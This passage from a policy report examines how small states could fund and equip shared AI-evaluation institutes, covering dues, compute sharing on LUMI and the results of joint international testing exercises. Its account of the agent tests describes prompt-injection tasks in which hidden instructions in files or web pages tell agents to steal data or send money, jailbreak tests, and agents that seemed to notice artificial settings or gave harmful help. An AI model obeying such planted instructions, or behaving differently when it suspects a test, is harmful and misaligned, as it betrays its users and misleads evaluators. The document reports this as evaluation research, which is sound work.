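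A cap would reduce this danger. If no member could pay more than a quarter of the budget, A and B would each pay $2.5 million, C's dues would rise to about $2.1 million, and H's would rise only from $100,000 to about $143,000. Losing A would then cost $2.5 million a year, and the reserve would last two years instead of 15 months. The smaller members would pay somewhat more, but this seems a good bargain because the institute would be harder to bully.

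The members could also follow the court's example and each borrow enough to pay several years of dues in advance. Five years of funding for the whole institute would be $50 million, far less than a permanent endowment. If a dispute then arose in the second year, there would be time for it to ease or for A to elect a new government, as Fiji did during its dispute with the regional university.

### Charging AI companies in small markets

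A fee of 10 per cent of sales is probably unrealistic. The eight states are a tiny part of any large developer's business, and a company could raise its prices there, delay new products or leave. A 1 per cent fee would be easier to bear but would raise only $1 million, a tenth of the budget. The ECB can raise far more because the banks it supervises have large assets in countries they cannot easily leave.

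Many countries already require foreign companies to pay value-added tax on digital services, so their tax offices have ways to register these companies and check their sales, which should make the money easier to collect. Defining AI sales is harder when a company includes a chatbot in an office software subscription or earns its money from advertising.

Politics may be the larger obstacle. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies just before the first payments were due, because the United States had broken off trade talks over it. Eight small states that charged mostly American AI companies would have much less bargaining power than Canada. They could argue that the charge was a fee for a specific service rather than an ordinary tax, but a company that had not asked for a test might disagree.

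Local firms that use AI are easier to charge. Banks, insurers and telephone companies already pay for licences, and their regulators could charge slightly more to those that use AI to make decisions about customers. Governments could also add 1 per cent to the price of every AI contract they sign and send the extra money to the institute. This would raise $200,000 on contracts worth $20 million, so it would only supplement dues, but it would grow as governments bought more AI.

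An institute could remain independent under either fee if the law set the rate, a tax office collected the money and no payer had a say in the tests. Donations of money or computing from an AI company would be more dangerous, because the company could stop giving after a bad report. Even a compulsory fee leaves some risk where one company dominates. If a single developer made 60 per cent of AI sales in the eight states, its departure would cost a fee-funded institute $6 million a year, more than the loss of A.

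### New money for AI in developing countries

Governments and foundations announced several large AI funds in 2025 and early 2026, and some could in principle support evaluation. The announced amounts include both targets and commitments.

| Announcement | Amount | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI, a partnership for public-interest AI, Paris, February 2025 | $400 million at first, with a goal of $2.5 billion over five years | Initial commitments from governments, foundations and companies |
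| Africa AI Fund, Kigali, April 2025 | $60 billion | Target for public, private and charitable money |
| United Arab Emirates' AI programme for Africa, November 2025 | $1 billion | Promise by one government |
| Global fund on AI proposed by the UN secretary-general, February 2026 | $3 billion | Target |

None of these announcements gave an amount already paid in, and two named only targets, with no comparable sum to back them. Most of the money would go to computing, skills and AI projects rather than testing. A shared institute would have to persuade donors to spend part of it on evaluation, and should not hire permanent staff until it had a signed agreement.

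Donors seem to be becoming less generous to existing UN funds. The UN's Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office (MPTFO), which manages many pooled development funds, took in $818 million in 2025, 8.5 per cent less than the year before, according to its *2025 results factsheet* (2026). It passed on $1.06 billion that year, more than it received. A new AI fund would compete with these older funds for some of the same donors.

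If an institute won a grant, the timing of the payments could matter as much as the amount. Suppose a donor offers the eight states $10 million over four years. If the grant were spread evenly, their combined dues would fall to $7.5 million a year, then jump by a third to $10 million when it ended. If the donor instead gave $4 million in the first year, then $3 million, $2 million and $1 million, dues would start at $6 million and rise by $1 million a year until the members covered the full cost. They would find out whether their finance ministries were willing to keep paying while the donor was still there to help.

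## Who controls a shared computer

After agreeing on how to fund an institute, states would still have to decide whether to buy it a computer. A closed commercial model runs on its developer's machines, so owning a computer gives a tester no better access to it. The institute would need its own compute, bought or rented, to run open-weight models, study their internals, run agents in a secure environment and test local systems whose data must stay in the country.

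### The price of two tests

The phishing test needs 100,000 runs across five languages and four chatbots. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. Prices change often, so this example assumes $5 for every million tokens a model reads and $25 for every million it writes. Each prompt has 500 tokens and each reply 1,500. Another model then marks the reply, reading 3,000 tokens (the prompt, the reply and a marking guide) and writing 200.

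| Step | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots answer the prompts | 50 million | 150 million | $4,000 |
| Another model marks the replies | 300 million | 20 million | $2,000 |

The total is $6,000. If text in four of the five languages took twice as many tokens as in English, the total would be $10,800. Even that is probably less than the institute would pay the native speakers who write the prompts and check the marking.

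Agents cost more to test because they read and write far more text. In 2025 the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project led by researchers at Princeton University, ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models and nine benchmarks, for about $40,000. That is $1.84 a run, so 100,000 runs at the same price would cost $184,000. An agent that works for hours can cost much more. If it reads 20 million tokens, one attempt costs $100 before any discount for repeated text, and testing four models on 100 tasks, with ten attempts at each task, costs $400,000. Small states are therefore most likely to run short of money for compute on long agent tests.

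The second example is an open-weight model that the institute runs itself. Suppose the model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte. It would then need 1,000 gigabytes of memory just to load. Sixteen GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, would hold it comfortably with 141 gigabytes each. If each GPU rents for $3 an hour, all sixteen cost $48 an hour. Writing one model's share of the phishing replies, 37.5 million tokens, would take about ten hours at 1,000 tokens a second and cost about $500.

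But the team also has to install the model, fix whatever breaks and repeat the runs that went wrong. Two weeks' rent would be about $16,000. Then renting 64 GPUs for three days to retrain the model to stop refusing requests would cost another $14,000. The whole job would take about 10,000 GPU-hours and cost $30,000, and the GPUs would be idle for much of that time while the team worked.

Training a leading model takes far more compute than testing it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per weight for each token of training text, while running the model takes about two per weight for each token it reads or writes. Training on *D* tokens therefore takes about 3*D*/*T* times as much computation as a test that uses *T* tokens. With 20 trillion training tokens and 50 million test tokens, training takes about 1.2 million times as much.

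The gap in cost is smaller but still enormous. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) estimate that the most expensive training run of 2025 cost about $480 million, enough to pay for 16,000 of the $30,000 tests. Developers also pay for experiments and failed runs. A group of small states could therefore afford to test many frontier models even if it could never train one.

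### Where the world's AI chips are

In October 2025 the United States had AI computing equal to about 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to figures Abecassis and colleagues took from the research group Epoch AI. China had 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 between them. The United States had about 75 per cent of the world total, while all the countries outside the G7 and China together had only a few per cent. The figures cover only known computer clusters, so they miss unannounced machines.

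The New York Times reported in June 2025 that Oxford University researchers had found data centres specialised for AI in only 32 countries, leaving more than 150 with none. Such a count would not include a university with a few GPUs, but those are not enough to run the largest open models.

People in these countries can still rent machines elsewhere if they can afford to. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5 per cent of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing resources. A computer in the region would help most when the law forbids sending data abroad, as it might for patient records. But testing one hospital's software may need only one server in that hospital.

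### How European states share LUMI

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a European Union body in Luxembourg, buys supercomputers with member governments and gives researchers and companies access to them. Its board consists of the European Commission, 37 participating states and three private members, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026). The private members are industry associations. The Commission holds half the votes on buying and running the machines, so the states cannot outvote it.

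LUMI, in the Finnish town of Kajaani, is one of the largest of these computers. EuroHPC owns it. CSC, Finland's national computing centre, runs it on behalf of eleven countries, including Estonia, Iceland, Poland and the Netherlands, which joined later. The EU paid half of the original budget of just over €200 million, Finland paid about a quarter, and the other members paid the rest.

LUMI's *Resource allocation* explains that EuroHPC has half of the supercomputer's time and the member countries share the other half in proportion to what each paid. Sweden provided about 3.5 per cent of the funding and has a matching share of the system, according to NAISS's *LUMI Sweden*. Sigma2, which runs Norway's national supercomputers, estimates Norway's share at 2 per cent.

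Even 2 per cent is a lot of compute for testing. LUMI has almost 12,000 GPUs, so Norway's share equals about 240 of them running all year, or roughly 2.1 million GPU-hours. That would cover about 200 tests like the one above, or 100 if LUMI's older chips took twice as long.

Each country hands out its own share under its own rules, so a government could set aside time for its AI evaluators without asking the other members. A small state's right to machine time does not depend on winning votes on the EuroHPC board. Several members could each give part of their national share to a shared AI institute. If one member stopped contributing, the institute would lose only that member's part.

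LUMI gives each member a share of its computing hours but reserves no hardware for any of them, and everyone's jobs go into the same queue. This keeps the machine busy but makes it hard to guarantee that a test will start on a given day. An institute that had one week to examine a model before its release would have too little time for testing if its jobs waited in the queue for much of that week.

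The exception for emergencies is a "director's share", which provides time at short notice for urgent simulations, for example during a pandemic or a threat to national or EU security. Evaluators could use a similar rule, but the members would have to agree in advance on what counted as urgent, because otherwise the host's director would decide which country's suspect model was tested first.

States that did not pay for LUMI can use EuroHPC's half. Researchers in the EU or in countries associated with certain EU programmes can apply, and experts review the applications. Up to a fifth of EuroHPC's time is open to companies. According to LUMI's *Get Started*, the lead researcher must be employed by the applying organisation until at least three months after the allocation ends. A Maltese university can therefore compete for time on a machine that Malta did not help to buy. A research team in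 Kenya could take part only in a project led by someone based in the EU or an associated country, who could presumably end the work by leaving the project.

Peer review is a sensible way to choose between research projects, but it suits routine testing less well because reviewers tend to favor new ideas over repeating the same test on each new version of a chatbot. An evaluator that needs to repeat its tests would be safer with a national share than with EuroHPC's half.

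Finland, which hosts LUMI, has more influence over it than any other member. LUMI lists a strategic committee with a representative from each country and a smaller board for operations, and a Finn chairs both. But other countries do some of the work. The University of Tartu in Estonia, a country of 1.4 million people, runs the system that records each project's allocation and usage. Giving smaller members jobs like this spreads expertise and makes the host slightly less powerful.

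### Paying again for the next machine

Members that share a computer have to pay for a new one every few years. e-INFRA CZ's *About LUMI* gives LUMI's lifespan as 2021 to 2027. LUMI-AI, the successor for AI work, should open in the same data centre in the second half of 2027, with ten times LUMI's AI capacity.

Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026) puts LUMI-AI's total budget at more than €612 million, half from EuroHPC and half from six countries. Norway is paying €20.4 million for just over 3 per cent of the machine. That share will give Norway more computing power and storage than Olivia, its most powerful national supercomputer. For general research, this is a strong argument for pooling.

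Only Finland, Norway, Denmark, Estonia, Poland and Czechia are paying for LUMI-AI. Belgium, Iceland, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland belong to LUMI but not to the new group. They may have good reasons, including other machines of their own, but a shared institute that relied on computing hours from all eleven countries would have to negotiate again when LUMI closed.

Norway's €20.4 million payment is also far more than evaluation alone would justify. At current exchange rates, it would cover well over 600 of the $30,000 tests. A share this large makes sense only if climate scientists, universities and companies use most of it. An AI institute should seek a small part of a research computer that its members already want, rather than try to justify the purchase by itself.

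### AI Factories and their auditors

In June 2024 the Council of the EU, which represents member governments, adopted a regulation that gave public and private users, including small companies, access to "AI Factories". Each combines a supercomputer suited to AI with training and technical help. EuroHPC had chosen 19 by November 2025, according to EuroHPC JU's *Europe’s AI Factories network to boost innovation for European Startups and SMEs* (2025).

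It had also chosen 13 "antennas", national centres that connect local users to an AI Factory elsewhere. Cyprus, Iceland, Latvia, Malta, Moldova and North Macedonia are among the countries with one. This arrangement could work well for AI evaluation, because a small state gets a few people who know how to use the shared computer without having to build its own.

Companies can get computing time quickly. LUMI's *Access calls for AI Factories* describes a basic "playground", which newcomers can enter within two working days, and a "fast lane", which offers up to 50,000 GPU-hours with approval within four working days. Larger requests have fixed deadlines. Small AI companies can use the time for innovation free of charge, while other companies may have to pay.

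The fast lane would cover five of the $30,000 tests, and four days is quick enough for most evaluations. But it belongs to a programme for industry, including AI start-ups, not for public institutes that look for faults in companies' models. Governments that want evaluators to get access as quickly would probably need to create a separate route for them.

The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's accounts, reported in October 2025 that EuroHPC had cancelled or postponed several other projects when it moved money to the first AI Factories. In December 2024 EuroHPC awarded about €765 million to seven sites. Payments for infrastructure under the EU's Digital Europe programme came to only 19 per cent of that year's budget.

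The participating states had contributed €139.8 million to EuroHPC's 2021–27 programmes by the end of 2024, or 5 per cent of their target of almost €3 billion. This figure understates their contributions because it leaves out cash they paid directly to contractors. The auditors also found 14 of 39 new posts still vacant a year after EuroHPC should have filled them all. EuroHPC had €904.7 million in surplus cash at the time, so a cash shortage probably did not cause the vacancies.

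EuroHPC had also paid advances to a supplier with publicly known financial problems, and estimated that it could lose up to €88.4 million. A small regional institute that bought a computer would have much less money to absorb such a loss.

The auditors approved EuroHPC's accounts, but a financial audit does not cover whether users from small states get a fair share of machine time. As of January, the European Court of Auditors' *Indicative timetable of publication of reports from January 2026 to December 2026* (2026) listed another financial audit of bodies like EuroHPC but no special report on AI Factories.

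Other evidence on use is fairly positive. EuroHPC JU (2026) counts 2,334 projects that have received 145 million node-hours since December 2021, an average of about 62,000 each. (A node is one of the linked computers that make up a supercomputer.) An interim evaluation for the European Commission, quoted in a Council of the EU document, called EuroHPC "particularly effective" at building the infrastructure and giving researchers, industry and public bodies access. However, the Commission holds half of the votes in EuroHPC, and an award of machine time does not prove that the project achieved anything.

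*The European Union's AI Factories* (2025), a study of the first thirteen factories by the European think tank Interface, concluded that they suit research on training medium-sized models but cannot boost commercial AI across the EU at scale. Although this is a criticism of the EU's industrial policy, it is good news for evaluators, because their tests need much less compute than training even a medium-sized model.

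The EU's next step is "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 specialised AI chips. Evaluators have little reason to wait for them. Bertuzzi and Crofts (2026) reported in *EU's AI 'gigafactories' project plagued by tech and budgetary bottlenecks* that a shortage of funds and limited access to advanced technology were slowing the project.

### Owning, renting and accepting credits

A state or shared institute without a supercomputer can rent machines from a cloud company, or accept free credits from one or from an AI developer. Adan and colleagues use the term "infrastructure authority" for control over the compute, data, funding and model access that a test depends on. They distinguish it from design authority, because a team may design an excellent test and still be unable to run it.

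| | Share of a joint computer | Rented cloud | Donated credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Large payment at the start, cheap per hour if members use it fully | Payment for hours used | Free up to a limit |
| Control | Members set the rules, and users wait in a queue | Tester chooses when to run, within the provider's terms | Provider sets the amount, purpose and end date |
| Confidentiality | Public operator, but many other users | Private company runs the hardware | As for rented cloud, and the application may reveal the planned test |
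| Ageing of hardware | Members must buy a replacement | Provider buys new chips, and the tester can switch to them | Provider chooses which chips or models to offer |
| Risk of withdrawal | Host state could restrict access, or members could leave | Provider or its government could cut off access | Provider can decline to renew |

Renting is usually cheaper for an institute that tests only occasionally. Suppose it buys sixteen GPUs for $700,000, replaces them after four years and spends $100,000 a year on electricity, space and repairs. The yearly cost is $275,000. Renting the same GPUs all year at $3 an hour each would cost about $420,000, so buying saves money only if the institute uses them more than about 65 per cent of the time. An institute that ran five $30,000 tests a year would spend $150,000 on rent, so renting would be the better choice. Buying would be even less worthwhile if rents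 fell as newer chips arrived.

Confidentiality can justify paying more. A tester who sends secret questions to a closed model reveals them to its developer, wherever the tester's computer is. With an open-weight model, the questions can stay on the tester's machines, but if those machines are rented, the company that owns them may have its own interest in the results. Abecassis and colleagues note that Amazon, which sells cloud computing, has an $8 billion stake in Anthropic. There is no reason to think that Amazon would spy on a tester, but an institute comparing Anthropic's models with a rival's might prefer another cloud provider. The institute could own one or two secure servers for its most sensitive questions, such as those about biological weapons, and rent everything else.

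A jointly owned computer is safer from commercial pressure but still exposed to political pressure. The host government controls the building, the electricity and staff visas, much as Fiji did with the regional university. The chips are also mostly American, so states that own a computer together may still need the US government's permission to buy another.

Donated credits carry the greatest risk to independence. Adan and colleagues say an evaluator with credits has only partial infrastructure authority, because the provider can withdraw them. They count a philanthropic grant as money the evaluator controls for as long as the grant lasts. They also cite research by Meredith Whittaker, who argues that people who depend on companies' infrastructure may avoid awkward findings even if nobody tells them to.

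A cash grant is worth more to an evaluator than credits with the same face value, because the evaluator can spend cash with another provider. Credits are useful for training staff and trying out new tests. A shared institute could accept them for that work and use its own money for any test whose results it plans to publish. It could also practise moving a test between cloud providers before it has to do so in a hurry.

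### The Oxford blueprint for building models together

In a memo published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis and colleagues call on "bridge powers" to build frontier models together. They use the term for countries that have strong AI research but too little money or compute to keep up alone. They fear that without joint models, these countries will either depend on American or Chinese systems, whose owners could restrict access or misuse data, or fall behind by using less AI.

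Their economic argument is that countries could share the cost of training a model and each pay for their own use of it. Training costs the same however many people later use the model, while the cost of running it grows with the number of users. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter version on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training to writing a book and use to printing copies.

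The memo projects that in 2028 the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion and the largest computer cluster $20.6 billion. These figures extend past growth of 2.4 times a year for training runs and 1.9 times for clusters, and the memo quotes a warning about their reliability. If they are even roughly right, no small state and few mid-sized ones could pay such a bill alone.

The same argument supports pooling in AI evaluation, but for a different part of the cost. The fixed cost is the people who write the tasks, build the simulated inboxes and check whether the scores are meaningful. Compute is more like printing, because its cost grows with the number of models, tasks and attempts. If a group of states copied the blueprint by buying a huge computer first, it would be pooling the part of evaluation that is easiest to rent.

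In their blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues would let the partnership start on rented machines but have it rely on them less over time, because a foreign provider could cut off access, steal data or tamper with a model. This warning applies only partly to testing. A developer that lost its computers halfway through a training run could lose months of work, but a tester could usually repeat a two-week test elsewhere if it had kept copies of its tasks and software.

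Other parts of the plan carry over more easily. The memo recommends a few core facilities, with other computers spread among the members, and leaders who can act without waiting for every government to agree. It also describes work by France's supercomputing agency and the University of Bristol on training models across several centres while each centre keeps control of its own data. Testing this way is simpler than training because each country could run a shared test on its own records, as in the Pacific's joint audits.

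The partnership would also let evaluators study a frontier model's internals without asking a foreign company, which they can rarely do. But they would be testing their own governments' product, so they would need to be as independent of its builders as of a private developer. Most of the smallest states would not be founding members, since the plan is for countries that already have AI talent or compute to contribute. Those left out might have to ask the bridge powers for access, much as they now ask American companies.

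In their blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press developers not to release the weights of the most dangerous models, so the gap between open and closed models could grow. This may be the blueprint's most important warning for testers, since the $30,000 test is possible only because a developer has published the weights. If developers stopped publishing them, a shared computer would still be useful for older models and local systems, but its owners would have to negotiate for access to the newest models.

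## Joint AI testing so far: who gets the models and who decides

Government institutes have already tested AI models together. The Network published joint exercises in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, all intended to improve testing methods rather than judge particular models. There seem to have been none since. As of October 2026, Adan and colleagues knew of no later exercise, and AISI's account of the Network's July 2026 meeting in Seoul describes guides and papers but no new joint test.

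### One model, three institutes and different scores

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the Network was then called, began with a pilot on Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested it on school arithmetic, reading questions, some with no answer in the text, and exam questions in 14 languages. The members wanted to find out whether three teams would get the same result, and they knew that the first two benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal much about the model.

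Singapore's team initially scored the model at 89.9 per cent on arithmetic, while the American team got 96.4 per cent. The teams shared their code, read each other's logs, and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the model's answers and how much text it let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent.

On the reading test, the same model scored 73.3 out of 100 when the British team tested it, 77.5 for the Singaporean team and 82.7 for the American team. The gap was not a mistake, because the Americans had spent longer improving their prompts and had told the model to reason step by step. If a ministry required a score of 80, the model would pass only in the American team's test. A shared institute would therefore have to publish its prompts and settings with its scores so that its members could compare those scores with anyone else's.

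The American institute ran the language test alone. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but the worked examples in the prompts were all in English, which may have caused part of the gap. The members concluded that native speakers should help with such tests.

### Ten languages and a machine marker

Native speakers did much more in the second exercise, which Singapore and Japan led. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules). The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. Singapore ran the tests. A third model marked the replies as acceptable or unacceptable,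 then people at the institutes marked them again. Where the two disagreed, the human mark counted.

On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's replies were acceptable, compared with 73.7 per cent of the other's. Vij and colleagues do not reveal which model got which score, so a government could not use the results to choose between the models. Most languages scored slightly lower than English, though privacy protections were weaker in English than in some other languages.

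The models were weakest at resisting jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable replies only about half the time. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on one type of harm. A Kenyan ministry that chose a chatbot by its English score could easily miss that difference.

The machine marker's judgements differed from those of human reviewers on more than 5 per cent of replies in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9 per cent in Japanese. It often accepted replies that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. One prompt was about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model explained what the sample needed and suggested consulting a lawyer. The machine marker accepted this reply, but the human reviewer thought it encouraged the test.

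Local law caused a different problem. Canada's institute translated prompts into Cantonese for Hong Kong, then judged the replies from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt concerned copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but its copyright in Canada had expired in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested anything illegal. A shared institute with ten members would have to account for ten sets of laws, and would need a local lawyer as well as a translator to check some prompts.

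Britain led a separate set of cybersecurity tests, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). It ran Mistral Large ten times on each of 40 hacking tasks, in English and Korean, and ten times on each of 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark. This time the members agreed on prompts and used Britain's Inspect software from the start, which saved much of the time the pilot teams had spent reconciling results.

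### Agents and Kenya's fraud tasks

The third exercise tested agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports the work of nine members, all except the United States. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The agents used simulated tools, so they sent no real emails and moved no real money.

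Some tasks asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or send money to a stranger. A third group was innocent but risky. In one task, the agent had to post a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password. Most tasks came from public benchmarks, but Kenya wrote ten new ones on frauds such as phishing and impersonation, along with the tools they needed. These ten tasks made up about an eighth of the fraud tasks.

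The larger, closed model passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average, and the smaller, open-weight model passed 23 per cent. Neither passed more than 57 per cent in any language. These rates were far below those for chatbots in the earlier exercise, but not every failure involved harm, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or, on a risky task, could not work the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks. Seah and colleagues suggest reporting each kind of task separately, which would be much more useful to a ministry that wanted to know whether an agent was dangerous or just bad at the tasks.

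The sets of tasks were also small. With 156 tasks, the margin of error on a pass rate of 46 per cent is about eight percentage points either way. With ten tasks it can be about 31 points, so Kenya's tasks could reveal ways an agent fails but could not measure how often it would help with Kenyan frauds. Each result came from a single run.

Machine marking worked worse for agents than for chatbots. One machine marker's marks differed from people's on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23 to 41 per cent. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kiswahili had not been among the six problem languages in the chatbot exercise, so a marker that works for conversations may still need checking before it is used for agents.

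The markers were usually too lenient. In one task the agent had to move money out of stolen accounts, and the markers classed the request as innocent. Leniency can distort comparisons between languages if it is greater in one than in another. Suppose an agent behaves unsafely in half of its tasks in both English and Kiswahili. If the marker misses 10 per cent of the unsafe cases in English and 40 per cent in Kiswahili, it will report unsafe behaviour in 45 per cent of English tasks but only 30 per cent of Kiswahili ones, and the agent will wrongly appear safer in Kiswahili.

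Translation also broke some tests. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool that had to recognise it, the tool would fail. Some agents seemed to notice that the setting was artificial. One created a false identity for a US social security number application, then advised the user to run such simulations responsibly.

Britain led the cybersecurity tests and ran them with Australia and the EU AI Office (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). They tested two open-weight models on 119 hacking tasks and varied the settings. Changing the prompts or removing a tool made no significant difference. Making more than five attempts at a task did little to reduce uncertainty, and neither model gained much from using more than a million tokens.

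This would help an institute with little money, but it may not hold for newer models. Britain's institute has since warned that low-budget tests can understate what models can do, and many agents now work on a problem for far longer. A shared institute should run a few tasks with a much larger budget before deciding that a small one is enough.

### Who ran the models

Adan and colleagues read the reports of all three exercises and recorded what each institute did. They had 29 records, because nine of the ten institutes took part in all three exercises and the United States missed one. Singapore and Britain had a documented role in all three, and the other eight institutes each had a documented role in two. The table shows the number of exercises that each institute led, ran models in or helped to design.

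| Institute | Led | Ran models | Led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it. Kenya's part in the pilot is unknown, because the pilot report names only the three leaders. In the second exercise, Kenyan staff marked Kiswahili replies and wrote the analysis of them. In the third, they wrote the fraud tasks, translated and marked tests, and helped analyse the cybersecurity logs. Both papers list them as co-authors.

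Kenya thus gained more influence over the content of the tests, but Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and led the scoring and analysis. Four institutes contributed substantially to the design of the third exercise without leading it, and Kenya is the only one of them with no record of running a model. Among the others, South Korea ran one of the models at eleven randomness settings, and France tried different instructions for the machine marker.

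A lack of money cannot fully explain this pattern, because Canada has no record of running models either. Its institute translated and marked Cantonese and Farsi, wrote the analyses and studied cybersecurity logs, much as Kenya's did for Kiswahili. By contrast, the EU AI Office ran tests in the third exercise but has no record of designing them.

Canada and Kenya may both have preferred language work. Several of the models were open-weight and the main testing software was free, so Kenya would not have needed a developer's permission to run them, but it would have needed computing and people. Adan and colleagues estimate that the third paper has four Kenyan authors, nine Canadian and twelve from Singapore. A small team might explain Kenya's role, but it is a weaker explanation for Canada's.

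### Twelve African evaluation projects

Adan and colleagues also studied twelve AI evaluation projects that involved African languages, institutions or users between November 2022 and December 2025. They chose the projects from more than 200 sources. Three researchers assessed each project separately, then agreed on a description. Kenya's work in the second and third joint exercises counts as two of the twelve.

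| Project | Who controlled the design | Who controlled the infrastructure | Independence of African evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's multilingual exercise | Others | Others | None |
| Network's agent exercise | Kenya in part | Others | Minimal |
| Barcelona study of fetal scans, Georgia Tech study of medical chatbots | Others | Others | Not assessed |
| Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench, tests in African languages | African teams | Others | Partial |
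| InkubaLM, a language model from South Africa | African team | African team in part | Partial |
| Sunbird AI's speech recognition study, SAfriSenti's study of tweets | African teams | African teams | High |
| Kenyan critique of a medical benchmark, Rwandan review of AI in universities | African-led teams | None needed | Over the critique or review only |

The two most independent projects were cheap. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used about 20 hours of GPU time, which it paid for with a foundation grant. SAfriSenti's team used university computers and paid cloud services to study more than 115,000 tweets in five southern African languages, and volunteers labelled the data. Both teams had enough computing power for what they wanted to study, and no provider could take it away partway through.

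Uhura's team had less control. Its members, part of the African research community Masakhane, designed and translated the tests, but they ran some of them on OpenAI's models with free credits from OpenAI. Several co-authors worked for OpenAI. The team still published its results, but OpenAI could have ended its access to the models. IrokoBench depended on five separate short-term sources of money, credits and model access, each requiring its own application.

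In the Barcelona study, hospitals in five African countries supplied scans, and ten co-authors from African institutions received credit for collecting images, but researchers in Spain designed and ran the analysis. They used a single ordinary graphics card, so better hardware would not have been enough for the hospitals to do the analysis themselves. The hospitals lacked the specialists and the role in the project that they needed.

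Across the projects, African teams that controlled the design but not the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues treat this as a pattern in their cases rather than a statistical result, and they acknowledge that their definitions produce part of it. They define independence to include being able to run and repeat tests, so a team without reliable access to either computing or models cannot score highly, however freely it designs and publishes.

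The evidence is also limited because it comes entirely from documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members', so some tests may have gone unrecorded. Documents also cannot show whether an institute turned down a role or never had the chance to take it. The two sets of evidence overlap because both include Kenya's joint work. The study gives good reason to ask who can repeat a test, but it does not prove that giving an institute more computing would make it independent.

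The closest thing to a minimum standard is AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's 2025 standard for third-party evaluation. Adan and colleagues found that none of the eight projects in which Africans evaluated models documented all of AEF-1's minimum conditions. They add that few academic evaluations anywhere would document them all.

AEF-1 applies once an evaluator has a model to test, and it covers one evaluation at a time. A shared institute would also need to know whether it could test the next version. Organisations that already had good infrastructure did most of the drafting of AEF-1, and Adan and colleagues want poorer evaluators to have a say in future standards.

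### Models that nobody can download

The first two joint exercises used models that anyone could already download. Britain's institute also tests models before their release, but only with developers' permission. In August 2026 the journalist Paul Sandle reported that it had voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Even with this access, the institute's researchers do not receive information about how developers train the leading models, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

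The public cannot easily check which models the institute tests. In January 2026 the government was asked in a parliamentary question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access to their models that Google DeepMind had given it to Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government did not give a running commentary on models being tested (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). A small state that relied on British tests might therefore not know whether a particular model had been tested.

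The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants a regulator that can compel developers to hand over models for testing and set conditions for their release (MLex, *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, 2026). Narayan defended the voluntary system in August but did not rule out a law (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026). A British law could make the UK AI Security Institute's access to models more secure, but it would not by itself give other countries a right to the results.

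The United States has more control over early access because most of the leading developers outside China are American. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes an executive order under which the American government would see some models before any other "trusted partner". A classified threshold determines which models this covers.

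The administration has also refused to release key documents about its testing framework, despite a September agreement that followed a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A foreign institute hoping to test a model early would therefore struggle to find out when it might be able to. Access after release is not fully secure either. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) notes that the American government has shown it can have models withdrawn.

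Little is public about what access to models other states get. The European Union can demand access by law, but a group of small states elsewhere cannot. Such a group also lacks the leverage over developers that a bank supervisor has over local banks. None of the five African benchmarking projects in Adan and colleagues' study reported access to an unreleased model or to the internals of a closed one.

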